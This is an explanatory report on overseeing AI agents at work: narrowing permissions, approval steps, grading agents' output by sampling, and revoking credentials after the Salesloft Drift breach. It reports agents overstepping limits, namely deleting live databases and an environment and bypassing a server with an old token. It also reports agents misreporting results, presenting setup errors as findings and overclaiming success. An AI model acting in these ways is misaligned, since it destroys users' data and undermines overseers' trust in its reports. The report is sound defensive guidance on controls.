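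Better models may reduce the problem, but a firm shouldn't wait for them. Crane stresses that he was paying for the most capable model available. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a newer model, Claude Opus 5, mistook a working database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups restored only part of the data. These cases reached the news because they went badly, so they can't be used to estimate how often such mistakes happen.

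### Separate identities and narrower permissions

A separate identity would probably have helped most at AWS, because somebody would have had to decide whether Kiro's own role should include deleting live environments. AWS now advises customers to give agents narrower roles than people doing equivalent work. It also recommends asking how much damage would be acceptable if the agent did something unintended. That is easier to answer than NIST's question to the industry about which actions an agent will need.

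AWS customers can combine several limits, and an agent can take an action only if all of them allow it. In set notation:

E = R ∩ B ∩ S

Here E is the set of actions the agent can take, and R is the set its role allows. B is a permission boundary, a maximum that the security team attaches to the role. S is a session policy, a further limit for one piece of work. If the role allows reading, writing and deleting, the boundary allows reading and writing, and the session policy allows only reading, the agent can only read. Adding a limit can never give the agent more access, so a mistake in one limit does less harm if the others are correct.

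The permission boundary is the most useful of the three for coding agents. A developer who uses an off-the-shelf tool chooses which role it runs under, and may well choose their own. The security team can put the boundary on the agent's role in advance, but this has no effect on an agent running under the developer's role. The firm therefore also has to stop agents from using human roles, which is harder because the developer's credentials are on the same laptop as the agent.

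At PocketOS, giving the agent a separate identity would have achieved little by itself. An agent with its own limited account could still have used the domain token, and Railway's system would have treated the request as coming from PocketOS. A narrower scope on that token would have stopped the deletion. Running the agent in a closed environment that contained only its own credentials would also have stopped it, and this approach protects against forgotten tokens too.

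Railway recommends connecting agents through its own MCP server, where the user approves access to particular projects in a browser. The tokens are short-lived and aren't stored on the user's disk, unlike the long-lived static tokens that NIST also warns against. Abdelwahab adds that the server has a fixed list of tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That claims too much, because an agent with a terminal can ignore the server and use an old token, as PocketOS's agent did, until somebody finds and revokes the token.

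A restricted agent can still be useful. The team that runs the service behind Kiro has an agent that investigates alarms with read-only access to its AWS accounts. When an alarm went off at 2:33 one Sunday morning, the agent posted a diagnosis within 14 minutes, and the engineer on call decided what to do. According to *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read information. The agent can draft fixes, but a person has to review them. The team is describing its own product, though it has evidently decided against giving the agent a full engineer's role.

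### A second approver for destructive actions

If only 3.1% of an agent's actions change anything, as with the Kiro team's agent, an agent that takes 200 actions a day needs about six approvals, few enough for a person to consider each one properly. An agent that writes code or processes invoices will change things far more often, so the firm would have to require approval only for actions that are destructive or hard to undo.

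The person who receives the request also has to understand its consequences. "Delete volume 3d2c42fb" means little to most people, but almost anyone would stop at "delete the database that 40 rental firms are using". Railway's system could have produced a message of this kind because it has data on which services are using a volume. The agent's description would have been less reliable because the agent had misidentified the environment as staging.

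Crane wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message or an email. He also suggests making the user type the volume's name. This works well on people because it slows them down, but an agent can type the name as easily as it can send the original request. An email works only if the agent can't read the mailbox, and many office agents can. A prompt on the approver's phone would be safer.

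A second engineer would probably have been enough to prevent the Cost Explorer incident, if they had seen the plan before Kiro carried it out. At PocketOS, an approval rule inside Cursor would have worked only if Cursor had recognized the web request as a deletion. The same rule at Railway would have caught the request no matter which program sent it.

### Railway's 48-hour delay

Railway already had a good safeguard against accidental deletion, but only on its dashboard, the web page where people manage their systems. People who deleted a volume there had 48 hours to undo it. When a program sent the same command through the API, the deletion was immediate and permanent. Railway had designed the API for scripts that engineers had written and tested beforehand, but the agent used it to carry out a plan it had just generated.

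Within days, Railway extended its deletion delay to the API. According to Railway's *Changelog #0288*, a runaway script or an overeager agent can no longer wipe out data with one request. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups. The delay is the strongest of the fixes for PocketOS's problem because it works even when the token is too broad, the agent has misunderstood its task and nobody is watching. It also protects data when a person deletes the wrong database.

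The delay doesn't prevent an outage, but it would have let Crane restore PocketOS's volume within minutes instead of losing a weekend. It only helps if someone notices the deletion before the delay ends. Crane noticed immediately because his whole business depended on the database. If an agent deletes a rarely used archive at 5 p.m. on a Friday, the 48 hours will run out on Sunday, before anyone is back at work. A firm with data like that needs a longer delay or an alert that reaches someone at the weekend.

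An agent can also do lasting damage without deleting anything. It might overwrite every customer's address, or email one client's records to another. So firms still need backups that the agent's credentials can't reach, preferably with a different provider, and they need to practice restoring them. PocketOS would have learned from a practice run that its newest independent backup was three months old.

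For Cost Explorer, the equivalent would have been to build the new environment first and keep the old one running until the new one passed its tests. The manufacturer could similarly hold its invoice agent's payments to any new bank account for two days. Most suppliers can wait that long, and a clerk would have time to phone the supplier to check whether the account number had changed.

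## Epoch AI's test against an employee standard: performance review of agents

A two-day hold limits the damage from a bad payment, but neither it nor an access review shows how well the manufacturer's agent matches invoices. The firm needs a performance review for that. The research group Epoch AI has come close to running one for AI models by giving them its staff's tasks and grading the results by the standard it applies to staff.

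*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November results for six models, none of which met the standard on any task.

### Grading models as if they were staff

In an earlier round in October, Epoch gave six models of the time 11 tasks in five areas, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account, and about as much background as a new hire would. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

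Epoch scored the agents' work against a rubric listing what it would expect from an employee's version. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the agent (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

The rubric items they met may have been the easy ones, so they had not necessarily done 65% of the job. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The report may have met many rubric items, but its main conclusion came from a setup error. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or revised each of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it.

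Hong reports that in November, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Two Claude models matched a contractor's work in analyzing a data center, which is useful because many firms buy work from contractors and have an employee check it. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the important findings.

Epoch is one small organization with unusually demanding work, and these models may easily handle another firm's routine tasks. The test conditions were also harsher than most new hires face, since the models got one attempt and no help. But Epoch knows better than any outsider what it would accept from its staff, and it graded the work by hand. A firm that wants to know whether an agent can do a particular job should test it the way Epoch did rather than rely on Epoch's scores.

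### Why a benchmark rank is a poor guide

Epoch also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and GPT-6.2 Astra matched it (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*), but the two models were 17 points apart on Epoch's own work. In October, GPT-6 Astra was three points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index but level with it on the work. Some of this may be chance, because a dozen or so tasks with one attempt each is a small sample.

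Other tests of professional work rank models differently. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and law, but *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) calls it bad at software engineering. A manufacturer choosing a model for accounts payable can't tell from these rankings which model will match its invoices best.

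A performance review of an agent needs a standard written for the agent's job, and the standard has to cover what a good employee would mention without being asked. *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work from Surge AI, a company that sells training data, includes an example. A client called Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asked whether she should sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly answered that either date would qualify her for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, so she could lose the tax break if the sale fell through and she had to start again. The agent would still have received full marks under a rubric that checked only the answer to her question.

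For the invoice agent, the manufacturer could define a serious error as paying the wrong supplier, paying twice or getting the amount wrong by more than €100. Booking an invoice to the wrong month would be a minor error. The standard should also list things Dana would have raised on her own, such as a supplier whose prices have jumped 30% since the last order.

### How many invoices to check

Suppose the agent processes 5,000 invoices a month and makes a serious error in 2% of them, or 100. A clerk checks n invoices picked at random. The chance that any one of them is free of serious errors is 0.98, so the chance that all of them are is about 0.98ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one serious error, the firm needs

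0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3

which means 149 invoices. The formula treats each pick as independent. Because the clerk never picks the same invoice twice from a batch of 5,000, the exact answer is slightly lower, at 147. The table gives the exact numbers for other error rates, with the clerk's time at five minutes an invoice.

| Serious-error rate | Bad invoices in the month | Invoices to check | Clerk's time |
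|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 250 | 59 | 5 hours |
| 2% | 100 | 147 | 12 hours |
| 1% | 50 | 290 | 24 hours |
| 0.5% | 25 | 564 | 47 hours |
| 0.1% | 5 | 2,253 | 188 hours |

Twelve hours of review a month is reasonable for an agent that handles 5,000 invoices. Sampling is impractical for rare errors, though. If only five invoices were bad, the clerk would have to check nearly half of all invoices to be fairly sure of finding one of them. If some rare errors could be very expensive, the firm should check every risky invoice, such as those with new bank details, and sample the rest.

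The sample has to be random. If the clerk checks only invoices the agent flagged as doubtful, the review will miss the cases where the agent was confident but wrong. Complaints are also biased, because suppliers complain about late payments much more often than about being paid twice. The firm should draw the sample after the agent has finished the work, so that nothing in the task can indicate which invoices a person will check.

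Finding an error is easier than measuring how common errors are. If the clerk finds three serious errors among 147 invoices, the best estimate of the error rate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 6%. A fall from five errors in March to two in April is therefore very weak evidence that the agent has improved. If the agent stays unchanged for a year and the clerk finds 36 errors in 1,764 invoices, the interval narrows to roughly 1.4% to 2.8%.

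### Who should do the grading

These numbers also hold only if the clerk spots every serious error in the sample. A clerk who spots only 60% of them would have to check nearly 250 invoices to have the same 95% chance of finding one. A firm can measure the share a clerk spots by planting errors in the sample, as BNY could with its reviewers.

The grader shouldn't know who did the work. The manufacturer could mix the agent's 147 invoices with 50 that its clerks had processed and put them all in the same format. Blind grading would settle disputes like the one between BNY's payments team and its reviewers. Including the clerks' invoices also gives the firm a human error rate to compare with the agent's. If the clerks make serious errors in 3% of invoices, an agent that makes them in 2% is an improvement.

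Having another model do the grading would cost almost nothing and could cover all 5,000 invoices, but the Center for AI Safety argues in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* that an AI judge has the same limitations as the AI workers it grades. In the center's tests, one agent produced a convincing picture of a 3D design, and only someone who opened the project file and inspected the geometry could discover that it was fake. A judge that can't operate the design software reliably would miss this. The center also cites OpenAI's finding, from its own work benchmark, that an automated grader agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other.

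The five points matter more because models also tend to make the same mistakes. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* reports that when two models from different developers failed the same task, they shared at least one identical error 71% of the time, against a baseline of 30%. Toloka sells human-graded data, so it has a reason to publish such a figure. If the figure is roughly right, using a competitor's model for the grading would remove less of the problem than a firm might expect. A model can still usefully pick out extra invoices that look suspicious, as long as a person grades the random sample.

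### Dashboards and self-assessment

The volume figures on scorecards like BNY's are easy to collect but often misleading. GPT-6 Astra's failed pilot experiment would have appeared on a dashboard as one finished report, delivered quickly. If the invoice agent doubles its output to 10,000 invoices a month and still makes serious errors in 2% of them, its volume figure improves while the number of bad invoices rises from 100 to 200.

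Employees often write a self-assessment before a performance review. An agent can write one too, but Epoch's results are a strong reason to ignore it. Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better human work, so an agent choosing between its draft and a colleague's could send the client the worse one. Asking an agent to check its work and redo anything below standard has the same weakness, because it may judge that nothing needs redoing.

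Epoch saw a related problem when it tested agents on AI research. The agents had to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. Their best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's gains, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, the summary by Owen and Bye (2026), is subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

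A manager is also somewhat skeptical of Dana's opinion of her own work, but learns over the years how far to discount it. The manufacturer could do something similar by recording the agent's stated confidence for each sampled invoice and comparing it with the clerk's grade. If the agent is wrong as often when it reports high confidence as when it reports doubt, the firm should stop using its confidence to decide which invoices a person sees.

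### Judging an agent over weeks: Project Vend

Some failures don't show up in any single output. For about a month in spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat. Anthropic called the experiment Project Vend.

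The shop lost money. Customers talked the agent into discounts, and it sold metal cubes below cost. A grader who saw one of those discounts might have passed it as good customer service, and only the month's accounts showed their combined effect. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent to run such a business.

In December 2025 Anthropic reported on a second phase, with newer models and better tools. Loss-making weeks had become rare. One of the most useful changes was a procedure that required the agent to look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. An AI manager helped much less. It approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, as one would expect when one Claude model supervises another.

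So the manufacturer should review the agent's monthly results as well as individual invoices. It could compare total payments to each supplier with the previous year's, or count how often the agent accepted a price above the one on the purchase order. Each exception might have a reasonable explanation, but 400 in a month would suggest that suppliers had discovered what the agent lets through.

### A decision that follows from the result

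Epoch's test led to at least one decision. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Hong and colleagues report that Epoch now partly automates that step. Epoch gave the model this one step and kept the rest for its staff, without having to decide whether Fable was a good employee overall.

An employer can divide an agent's job into narrow tasks more easily than a person's, because an agent won't resent losing half of them. If most of the agent's errors are in foreign-currency invoices, the manufacturer could take those away and let it keep matching routine ones.

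The firm should choose its rule for responding to errors before it sees the results, or the manager who championed the agent will find reasons to excuse a bad month. For example, it might investigate the cause of any serious error, and return the agent to drafting payments for a person to approve after six or more errors in a monthly sample of 147. An agent with a true error rate of 2% would reach six errors in about 7% of months, and one with a rate of 5% would do so in about 75%. The firm can raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms but more missed problems, or lower it for the reverse.

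### What feedback can change

If Dana's manager tells her that she has been entering one supplier's discounts wrongly, she will probably get it right the next time and may check similar suppliers as well. An agent will repeat the mistake until somebody changes its setup. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that AI struggled to learn from experience in a test built on a complex board game. Claudius had the same trouble. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense in a shop where nearly all the customers were staff, the agent agreed and announced a plan to end its discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

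Detailed comments don't necessarily improve an agent's work much. In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article and judged it by whether he would use the result. He gave it about forty comments over two rounds, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). The model added the missing graphs and links, but new problems appeared and many inaccuracies remained. Ho decided he would rather rewrite the piece from scratch. Current models are considerably better, but a manager still has to weigh the time spent on comments against the time it takes to do the work.

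The best response depends on the cause of the error. If the agent misreads the supplier's tax number, a tool that checks the number against an official register will probably help more than an instruction to be careful. If it never mentions duplicate invoices because nobody asked it to, a sentence in the instructions may be enough. If it can't tell a fair price increase from an unfair one, the firm should take that decision away from it.

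Feedback to an agent has a big advantage over feedback to people because a corrected instruction can reach all 50 copies the same afternoon, but a bad correction spreads just as fast. The manufacturer should therefore keep the invoices its clerk has graded, with the correct answers, and run the agent on them again after every change. It also needs a new random sample each month. Otherwise its staff will gradually adjust the instructions until the agent does well on the old invoices, without necessarily doing better on new ones.

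Employee sanctions don't carry over to AI agents, because an agent has no pay or reputation to lose. *An AI Store Manager Helped Fire a Human Worker* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in August 2026 an AI store manager recommended firing a worker who had repeatedly been late. If the recommendation had been unfair, the store could have rewritten the agent's instructions or switched it off, but couldn't have made it regret the decision or worry about the next one.

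Promotion doesn't motivate an agent either, because it has no career to advance. When the manufacturer moves its agent from drafting payments to making them, the agent can simply do more. The model's developer can train the model further to change how it tends to behave, but the manufacturer, as one customer among thousands, usually can't. The manufacturer can, however, pay the agent's supplier only for invoices that pass the monthly sample, and make the error rate part of the sponsor's performance review.

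## The Salesloft Drift breach: revoking an agent's credentials

An agent that passes every monthly sample can still endanger the firm, because a thief can use its credentials without going through the agent. In August 2025, an attacker used tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chat agent, to copy data from companies that had connected Drift to their customer records.

Drift, which belongs to the software company Salesloft, chats with visitors to a company's website and passes likely buyers to the sales team. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce, where firms keep records of clients, sales and support requests. An administrator approved the connection by signing in to Salesforce, and Drift then held OAuth tokens for that customer.

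### From Salesloft's code to its customers' data

According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, and used it to download code and add a guest user. The attacker then entered Drift's systems on AWS, where customers' tokens were stored. In CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, a Google analyst explained that one token stolen from Salesloft was enough to reach the tokens of any organization linked to Drift.

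The theft from Salesforce ran from August 8 to at least August 18. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's advisory on the attack (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), describes how the attacker counted each customer's accounts, users and support cases and exported large volumes of data. The attacker then searched the data for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Support cases are worth searching because people sometimes paste in passwords when asking for help.

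The weakness was Drift's standing access, meaning access that stays in force whether or not the agent is using it. Anyone who had the tokens could use them, even when no visitor was chatting. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the chat agent misbehaved. The attacker didn't have to trick it with a prompt injection, and a better model would have made no difference.

Estimates of how many organizations were affected vary because they count different things. Google told CyberScoop it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. The Hacker News (2025) counted 22 companies that had confirmed an impact by September. Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) mentions only "a small number of customers", though Salesforce has many customers and an interest in reassuring them. *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025), by the security company Palo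 Alto Networks, which lost data itself, puts the total in the hundreds. The total is probably several hundred, since many companies don't announce a breach if they can avoid it.

### Sixteen days of revoking access

Salesloft issued its first alert on August 19. It revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens with Salesforce's help the next day, and Google said the attacks stopped after that. But Drift also had credentials for other services, and dealing with those took until September.

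| Date in 2025 | Action | Credentials that could still work |
|---|---|---|
| August 20 | Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce | Drift's tokens for other services, and customers' API keys |
| August 28 | Google revoked the tokens for Drift Email, and Salesforce disabled its connection to Drift | API keys that customers hadn't revoked |
| September 5 | Salesloft took Drift offline | The same API keys |

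Google found on August 28 that the attacker had used Drift Email tokens on August 9 to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Until then, Salesloft had told customers without a Salesforce connection that the incident didn't affect them. A firm should therefore revoke an agent's access to every service it can reach, even if the first evidence of misuse comes from only one.

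Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens centrally by replacing its own client keys. It couldn't do this for API keys, so each customer had to sign in to each outside service, revoke the old key and create a new one. This is a strong reason to connect agents through OAuth, because the vendor can then cut off access for hundreds of customers at once.

Drift's settings listed each customer's connected services, but customers lost access to those settings when Salesloft took Drift offline. Anyone who hadn't copied the list by September 5 would have had to reconstruct it by checking the other services. A firm should keep its own list of what each agent connects to, somewhere that doesn't depend on the agent's supplier.

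Customers also had to search their Salesforce records for passwords and keys, replace any they found, and check the logs for signs of misuse. Revoking Drift's tokens did not disable a stolen AWS key, which could have kept working for years.

Salesloft's first notice asked administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce immediately, before anyone knew how the tokens had leaked. Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, about a week later, and Mandiant's final timeline shows the intrusion lasting until September 5. A customer who reconnected promptly may therefore have given a new token to a system that wasn't yet safe. Salesforce was more cautious and kept Drift disconnected when it restored its connection to Salesloft's main product on September 7.

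Some companies had removed the risk before the theft began. According to Sophos' *Salesloft Drift Security Incident* (2025), its Secureworks business had decommissioned Drift and all associated integrations in April 2025. Sophos itself still used Drift but had never connected it directly to Salesforce. These are the company's own statements, but they fit how the attack worked, since it depended on connections that still existed.

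### How to revoke an agent's access

Suppose the manufacturer discovers one afternoon that somebody has copied its invoice agent's credentials. It would have to do the following:

1. Stop the agent's runs, including scheduled and queued ones. Otherwise the agent may start again overnight.
2. Disable its identity, so that the directory issues no new tokens to it.
3. Revoke its refresh tokens at every service that issued one. An outside mail service may not know that the manufacturer has disabled the agent.
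4. Invalidate its access tokens where the service allows this, and wait for the others to expire.
5. Rotate any API keys it shared with other programs, which means replacing them and cancelling the old ones.
6. End any sub-agents it has started and revoke their credentials too.
7. Remove third-party consents, the approvals that let outside companies' software into the firm's systems on the agent's behalf.
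8. Secure its memory and decide what to delete.
9. Keep its logs and its entry in the register.

The first two steps may take only a minute, and in an emergency several people can work on the rest at once. A Microsoft Entra administrator can disable a single agent or a blueprint, or use a Conditional Access rule to block every agent identity in the firm. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* explains how to create this rule in report-only mode, which shows what the rule would block without blocking it. This is sensible for a planned change, but in an emergency somebody has to remember to enforce the rule. Preparing and testing it in advance would be safer.

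A firm should disable its agents first and delete them only after the investigation is over. If an administrator deletes a blueprint, Entra removes its agents in the background, and Microsoft warns that this cleanup may start hours or days later. The firm then has 30 days to restore the agents, one at a time.

### The last 59 minutes of a token

An access token can outlast the account it belongs to because the service receiving it may not check whether the account still exists. ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026), a series by a security consultancy, explains that the service checks the token's signature and reads the expiry time and permissions from the token itself, without contacting Entra again. Microsoft's *Deactivate an app registration* accordingly says that a deactivated application gets no new tokens but can use existing ones until they expire.

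Suppose the invoice agent gets a 60-minute token at 14:00 and an administrator disables the agent at 14:01. If L is the token's lifetime in seconds, a its age when the firm disables the account, and r the number of calls per second, then whoever has the token can still make

N = r × (L − a)

calls. At ten calls a second, that is 10 × (3,600 − 60) = 35,400. This is close to the worst case. If the agent renews its token once an hour and the administrator acts at a random moment, the token will have 30 minutes left on average, enough for 18,000 calls.

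The firm can reduce this number by using shorter-lived tokens and continuous access evaluation, in which the identity system notifies a service of important events, such as a disabled account, so the service can reject a token before it expires. The table assumes ten calls a second and, for the first three rows, a token issued one minute before the firm disabled the agent.

| Arrangement | Time left | Possible calls |
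|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token | 59 minutes | 35,400 |
| 10-minute token | 9 minutes | 5,400 |
| 5-minute token | 4 minutes | 2,400 |
| Continuous checks, news takes 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 9,000 |
| Continuous checks, news takes 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 100 |

When Microsoft introduced these checks for users, it aimed for instant enforcement but warned that notice of an event could take up to 15 minutes to reach a service. In that worst case, a five-minute token without continuous checks would be safer. Microsoft also extends token lifetimes from the default of one hour to as much as 28 hours in sessions that use the checks, because it expects events to end access sooner. If notice of an event never arrived, a 28-hour token could allow about a million calls at the same rate.

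Continuous checks also cover fewer services for software than for people. For applications and other software accounts, they apply only to requests sent to Microsoft Graph, the channel through which programs reach data in Microsoft's products, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*. An outside payment service would still accept the invoice agent's token until it expired. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) reports that even on Graph, the token must include a marker showing that it supports the checks. The firm should look for that marker before an emergency.

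Short token lifetimes also make agents more dependent on the identity system. If 50 agents each use five services, replacing 60-minute tokens with 5-minute ones raises the number of renewals from 250 an hour to 3,000. A modern identity system can handle that easily, but if it goes down, every agent will stop within five minutes. This is probably acceptable for an invoice agent, because invoices can be processed later.

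The manufacturer could also limit how often the agent can call the payment service. If the agent rarely needs more than one call a second, and the service enforces that limit, a thief with the token could make 3,540 calls in the 59 minutes instead of 35,400. The limit has to be at the service because a gateway between the agent and its tools, like the one in AWS's probation scheme, can stop the agent immediately but can't stop a thief who sends the token straight to the service.

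### Standing access and slow detection

None of these measures would have helped much against the Drift attacker in the 12 days before the revocation. Short-lived access tokens are little protection if a thief also has refresh tokens or can keep collecting new tokens from the supplier's systems. The hour a token might have left is also short compared with 12 days. Slow detection is common with agents. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, organizations took hours or even days to detect and respond to incidents involving them.

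Restricting the internet addresses from which Drift's token could be used might have stopped much of the theft. Salesloft told customers that all genuine Drift traffic came from a known set of addresses, and that they should treat a successful connection from anywhere else as suspect. The attacker used rented servers and Tor, a network that hides a user's location. If a customer had set Salesforce to accept the token only from Drift's addresses, Salesforce would probably have rejected the attacker's requests. Such a strict rule would be a nuisance for staff, who travel and work from home, but an agent that runs in one data center can easily comply. The rule would fail if the attacker could send requests from inside Drift's own systems.

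A more thorough remedy is to replace standing access with just-in-time access, which *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) recommends for AI agents. A chat agent might then get permission to read one visitor's record for the length of one conversation. A thief who stole that permission would get one record instead of the whole customer list.

The agent still has to prove what it is before it can ask for access, and Surapani and colleagues point out that the credential it uses to do so could become a new master key. They would have that credential prove only which program is running, and have a separate system judge each request. An attacker who controlled the supplier's systems could still make requests, but would need thousands, each for a visitor who was supposedly chatting at that moment. That would be much easier to notice than one bulk export.

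### Copies, helpers and stored memory

Sub-agents can keep working after the firm has stopped the agent that started them. Suppose the invoice agent has 20 sub-agents, each with its own 60-minute token. If the firm disables only the main agent one minute after the tokens are issued, the sub-agents could make 708,000 calls before the tokens expire, at ten calls a second each. Surapani and colleagues list revocation across several handovers among the open problems, particularly when some of the agents belong to other companies. South warns that agents can create long chains of authority with no clear way to narrow it at each step. Within one firm, a workable rule is that a sub-agent's token can't be renewed and includes the ID of the agent that started the sub-agent, so that a service can block the whole group.

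If five agents share an API key, cancelling it stops all five, and an administrator may hesitate to do that during the working day. To retire one of them routinely, the firm can issue a new key, move the other four to it and then cancel the old one. If a thief has the key, the firm should cancel it first and accept the interruption.

Removing an agent's access also leaves in place any data it has already copied. When Salesforce cut off Salesloft in August 2025, Salesloft told customers that its other AI agents would continue to work with previously synced data. This was proper and useful to customers, but a firm that wants an agent's data gone has to delete the copies as well.

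The invoice agent's memory might include suppliers' bank details, a password from a forwarded email and a malicious instruction from an old invoice. The manufacturer should move the memory to a restricted archive, because deleting it all immediately would destroy evidence. It should also change any passwords it finds there and give the replacement agent only the entries that somebody has checked, since copying everything could pass on the malicious instruction. It can delete the archive once no investigation or legal duty requires it.

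Logs need to be stored where the agent can't erase them, so that a thief with its credentials can't either. The Drift attacker deleted the query jobs used to extract the data, but Larsen and colleagues found that the logs were intact, so customers could still investigate what the attacker had taken. Even a complete log takes some interpretation. Microsoft says that when Entra cleans up after a deleted blueprint, the actor is listed in the log as "Delete Agent Identities Task". To find the person responsible, an investigator has to look for the earlier entry for the blueprint's deletion.

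### Registered, active, suspended and retired

Firms sometimes treat revoking an agent's access and deleting the agent as the same thing. Surapani and colleagues recommend four separate states, which let a firm cut off an agent while preserving its records. For the invoice agent, they could work like this:

| State | What the agent can do | What the firm keeps | Common reason for entering it |
|---|---|---|---|
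| Registered | Nothing yet | Its purpose, sponsor, tools and proposed access | Somebody proposes the agent |
| Active | Process invoices within its permissions | A running log | The firm approves it |
| Suspended | Nothing | Its settings, memory and log | The firm suspects a problem |
| Retired | Nothing, permanently | Its log and register entry | The firm no longer needs it |

The paper's triggers for revocation include the end of a task, a cancelled workflow, a removed tool, a changed prompt or model, poisoned memory, a leaked credential, unusual patterns of calls, and a detected prompt injection. Different triggers need different responses. If the manufacturer closes its Polish business, it can retire the Polish invoice agent. If the agent suddenly makes ten times its usual number of calls, suspending it is better, because the cause may just be a busy month-end.

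Some of these triggers don't apply to employees. A firm wouldn't revoke Dana's access because she read a fraudulent email, but an agent that has stored a malicious instruction in its memory may follow it again later. When an agent's prompt changes, the firm's publishing system could automatically suspend the agent until it passes its tests again.

Software should be allowed to suspend an agent, but a person should decide whether to reactivate it, for the same reason that Microsoft lets sponsors disable agents but not re-enable them. The reactivated agent should get new credentials, since the old ones may be why it was suspended. Each suspension also needs an end date. For example, the firm could retire the agent after 90 days unless its sponsor explains why it should stay.

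### How an agent's exit differs from an employee's

Surapani and colleagues consider revocation harder for agents than for departing staff. Completing the revocation is harder, but stopping an agent is easier. The manufacturer doesn't have to give the agent notice, follow a dismissal procedure or worry about a lawsuit, because an agent has no legal claim to stay. It can also suspend the agent on a vague suspicion, whereas suspending Dana on one would be unfair.

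Dana's access can also outlast her account. Microsoft says its Azure DevOps service, for example, may take up to an hour to detect that an administrator has deleted a user's account. But if Dana took one action every 30 seconds, she would take only 118 in the same 59 minutes in which the agent could take 35,400.

The firm can also ask Dana at her exit interview which accounts she used and where she saved her files. It can ask an agent the same questions, but the agent may omit a key it found in a file months ago, so the firm has to search its own systems. Dana's work for the firm ends when she leaves, but a colleague could copy the invoice agent's instructions and run them under a new account. The register should therefore link copies to the original, so that if the firm retires one agent because of a fault, it knows to check the others.

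Dana will remember some of what she learned, so the firm has to rely on her confidentiality agreement. The firm can erase an agent's memory, but only if it has kept track of every copy from the start.

### How many firms retire agents properly

Only 21% of organizations had a formal process for decommissioning AI agents, according to a January 2026 survey of 418 IT and security professionals reported in Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026). The alliance calls the permissions and credentials that old agents leave behind "retirement debt".

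Firms manage the start of an agent's life better than its end. The Cloud Security Alliance's survey summary, *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), reports that 59% of firms clearly document what an agent is for and 68% review its permissions, but only 19% are highly confident that they fully retire their agents. A leftover agent, like the old permissions of an employee who has changed roles, causes no inconvenience until something goes wrong.

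Token Security, which sells tools for managing agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. If the respondents were a random sample, the 21% would have a margin of error of about four points, but an online survey may attract people who already worry about the subject. Respondents also may not know about all their agents. Although 68% were highly confident that they could see them all, 82% had discovered unknown ones in the past year. A firm can't retire an agent it doesn't know about, so the true position may be worse than the 21% suggests.

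A breach in June 2026 shows the risk of leaving old credentials active, which applies equally to an AI agent's forgotten test keys. Klue, which sells information about business competitors, held tokens for its customers' Salesforce accounts, as Drift had. ThaiCERT's *Salesforce Disables Klue Integration After OAuth Token Theft Affects Some Customer Data* (2026) cites the security firm Huntress, which found that attackers got in with an old testing credential that Klue had stopped using but never disabled. They then added code to collect customers' tokens. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, reported in its *Cybersecurity Alert* that more than a dozen organizations, including several security companies, had confirmed that the breach affected them.

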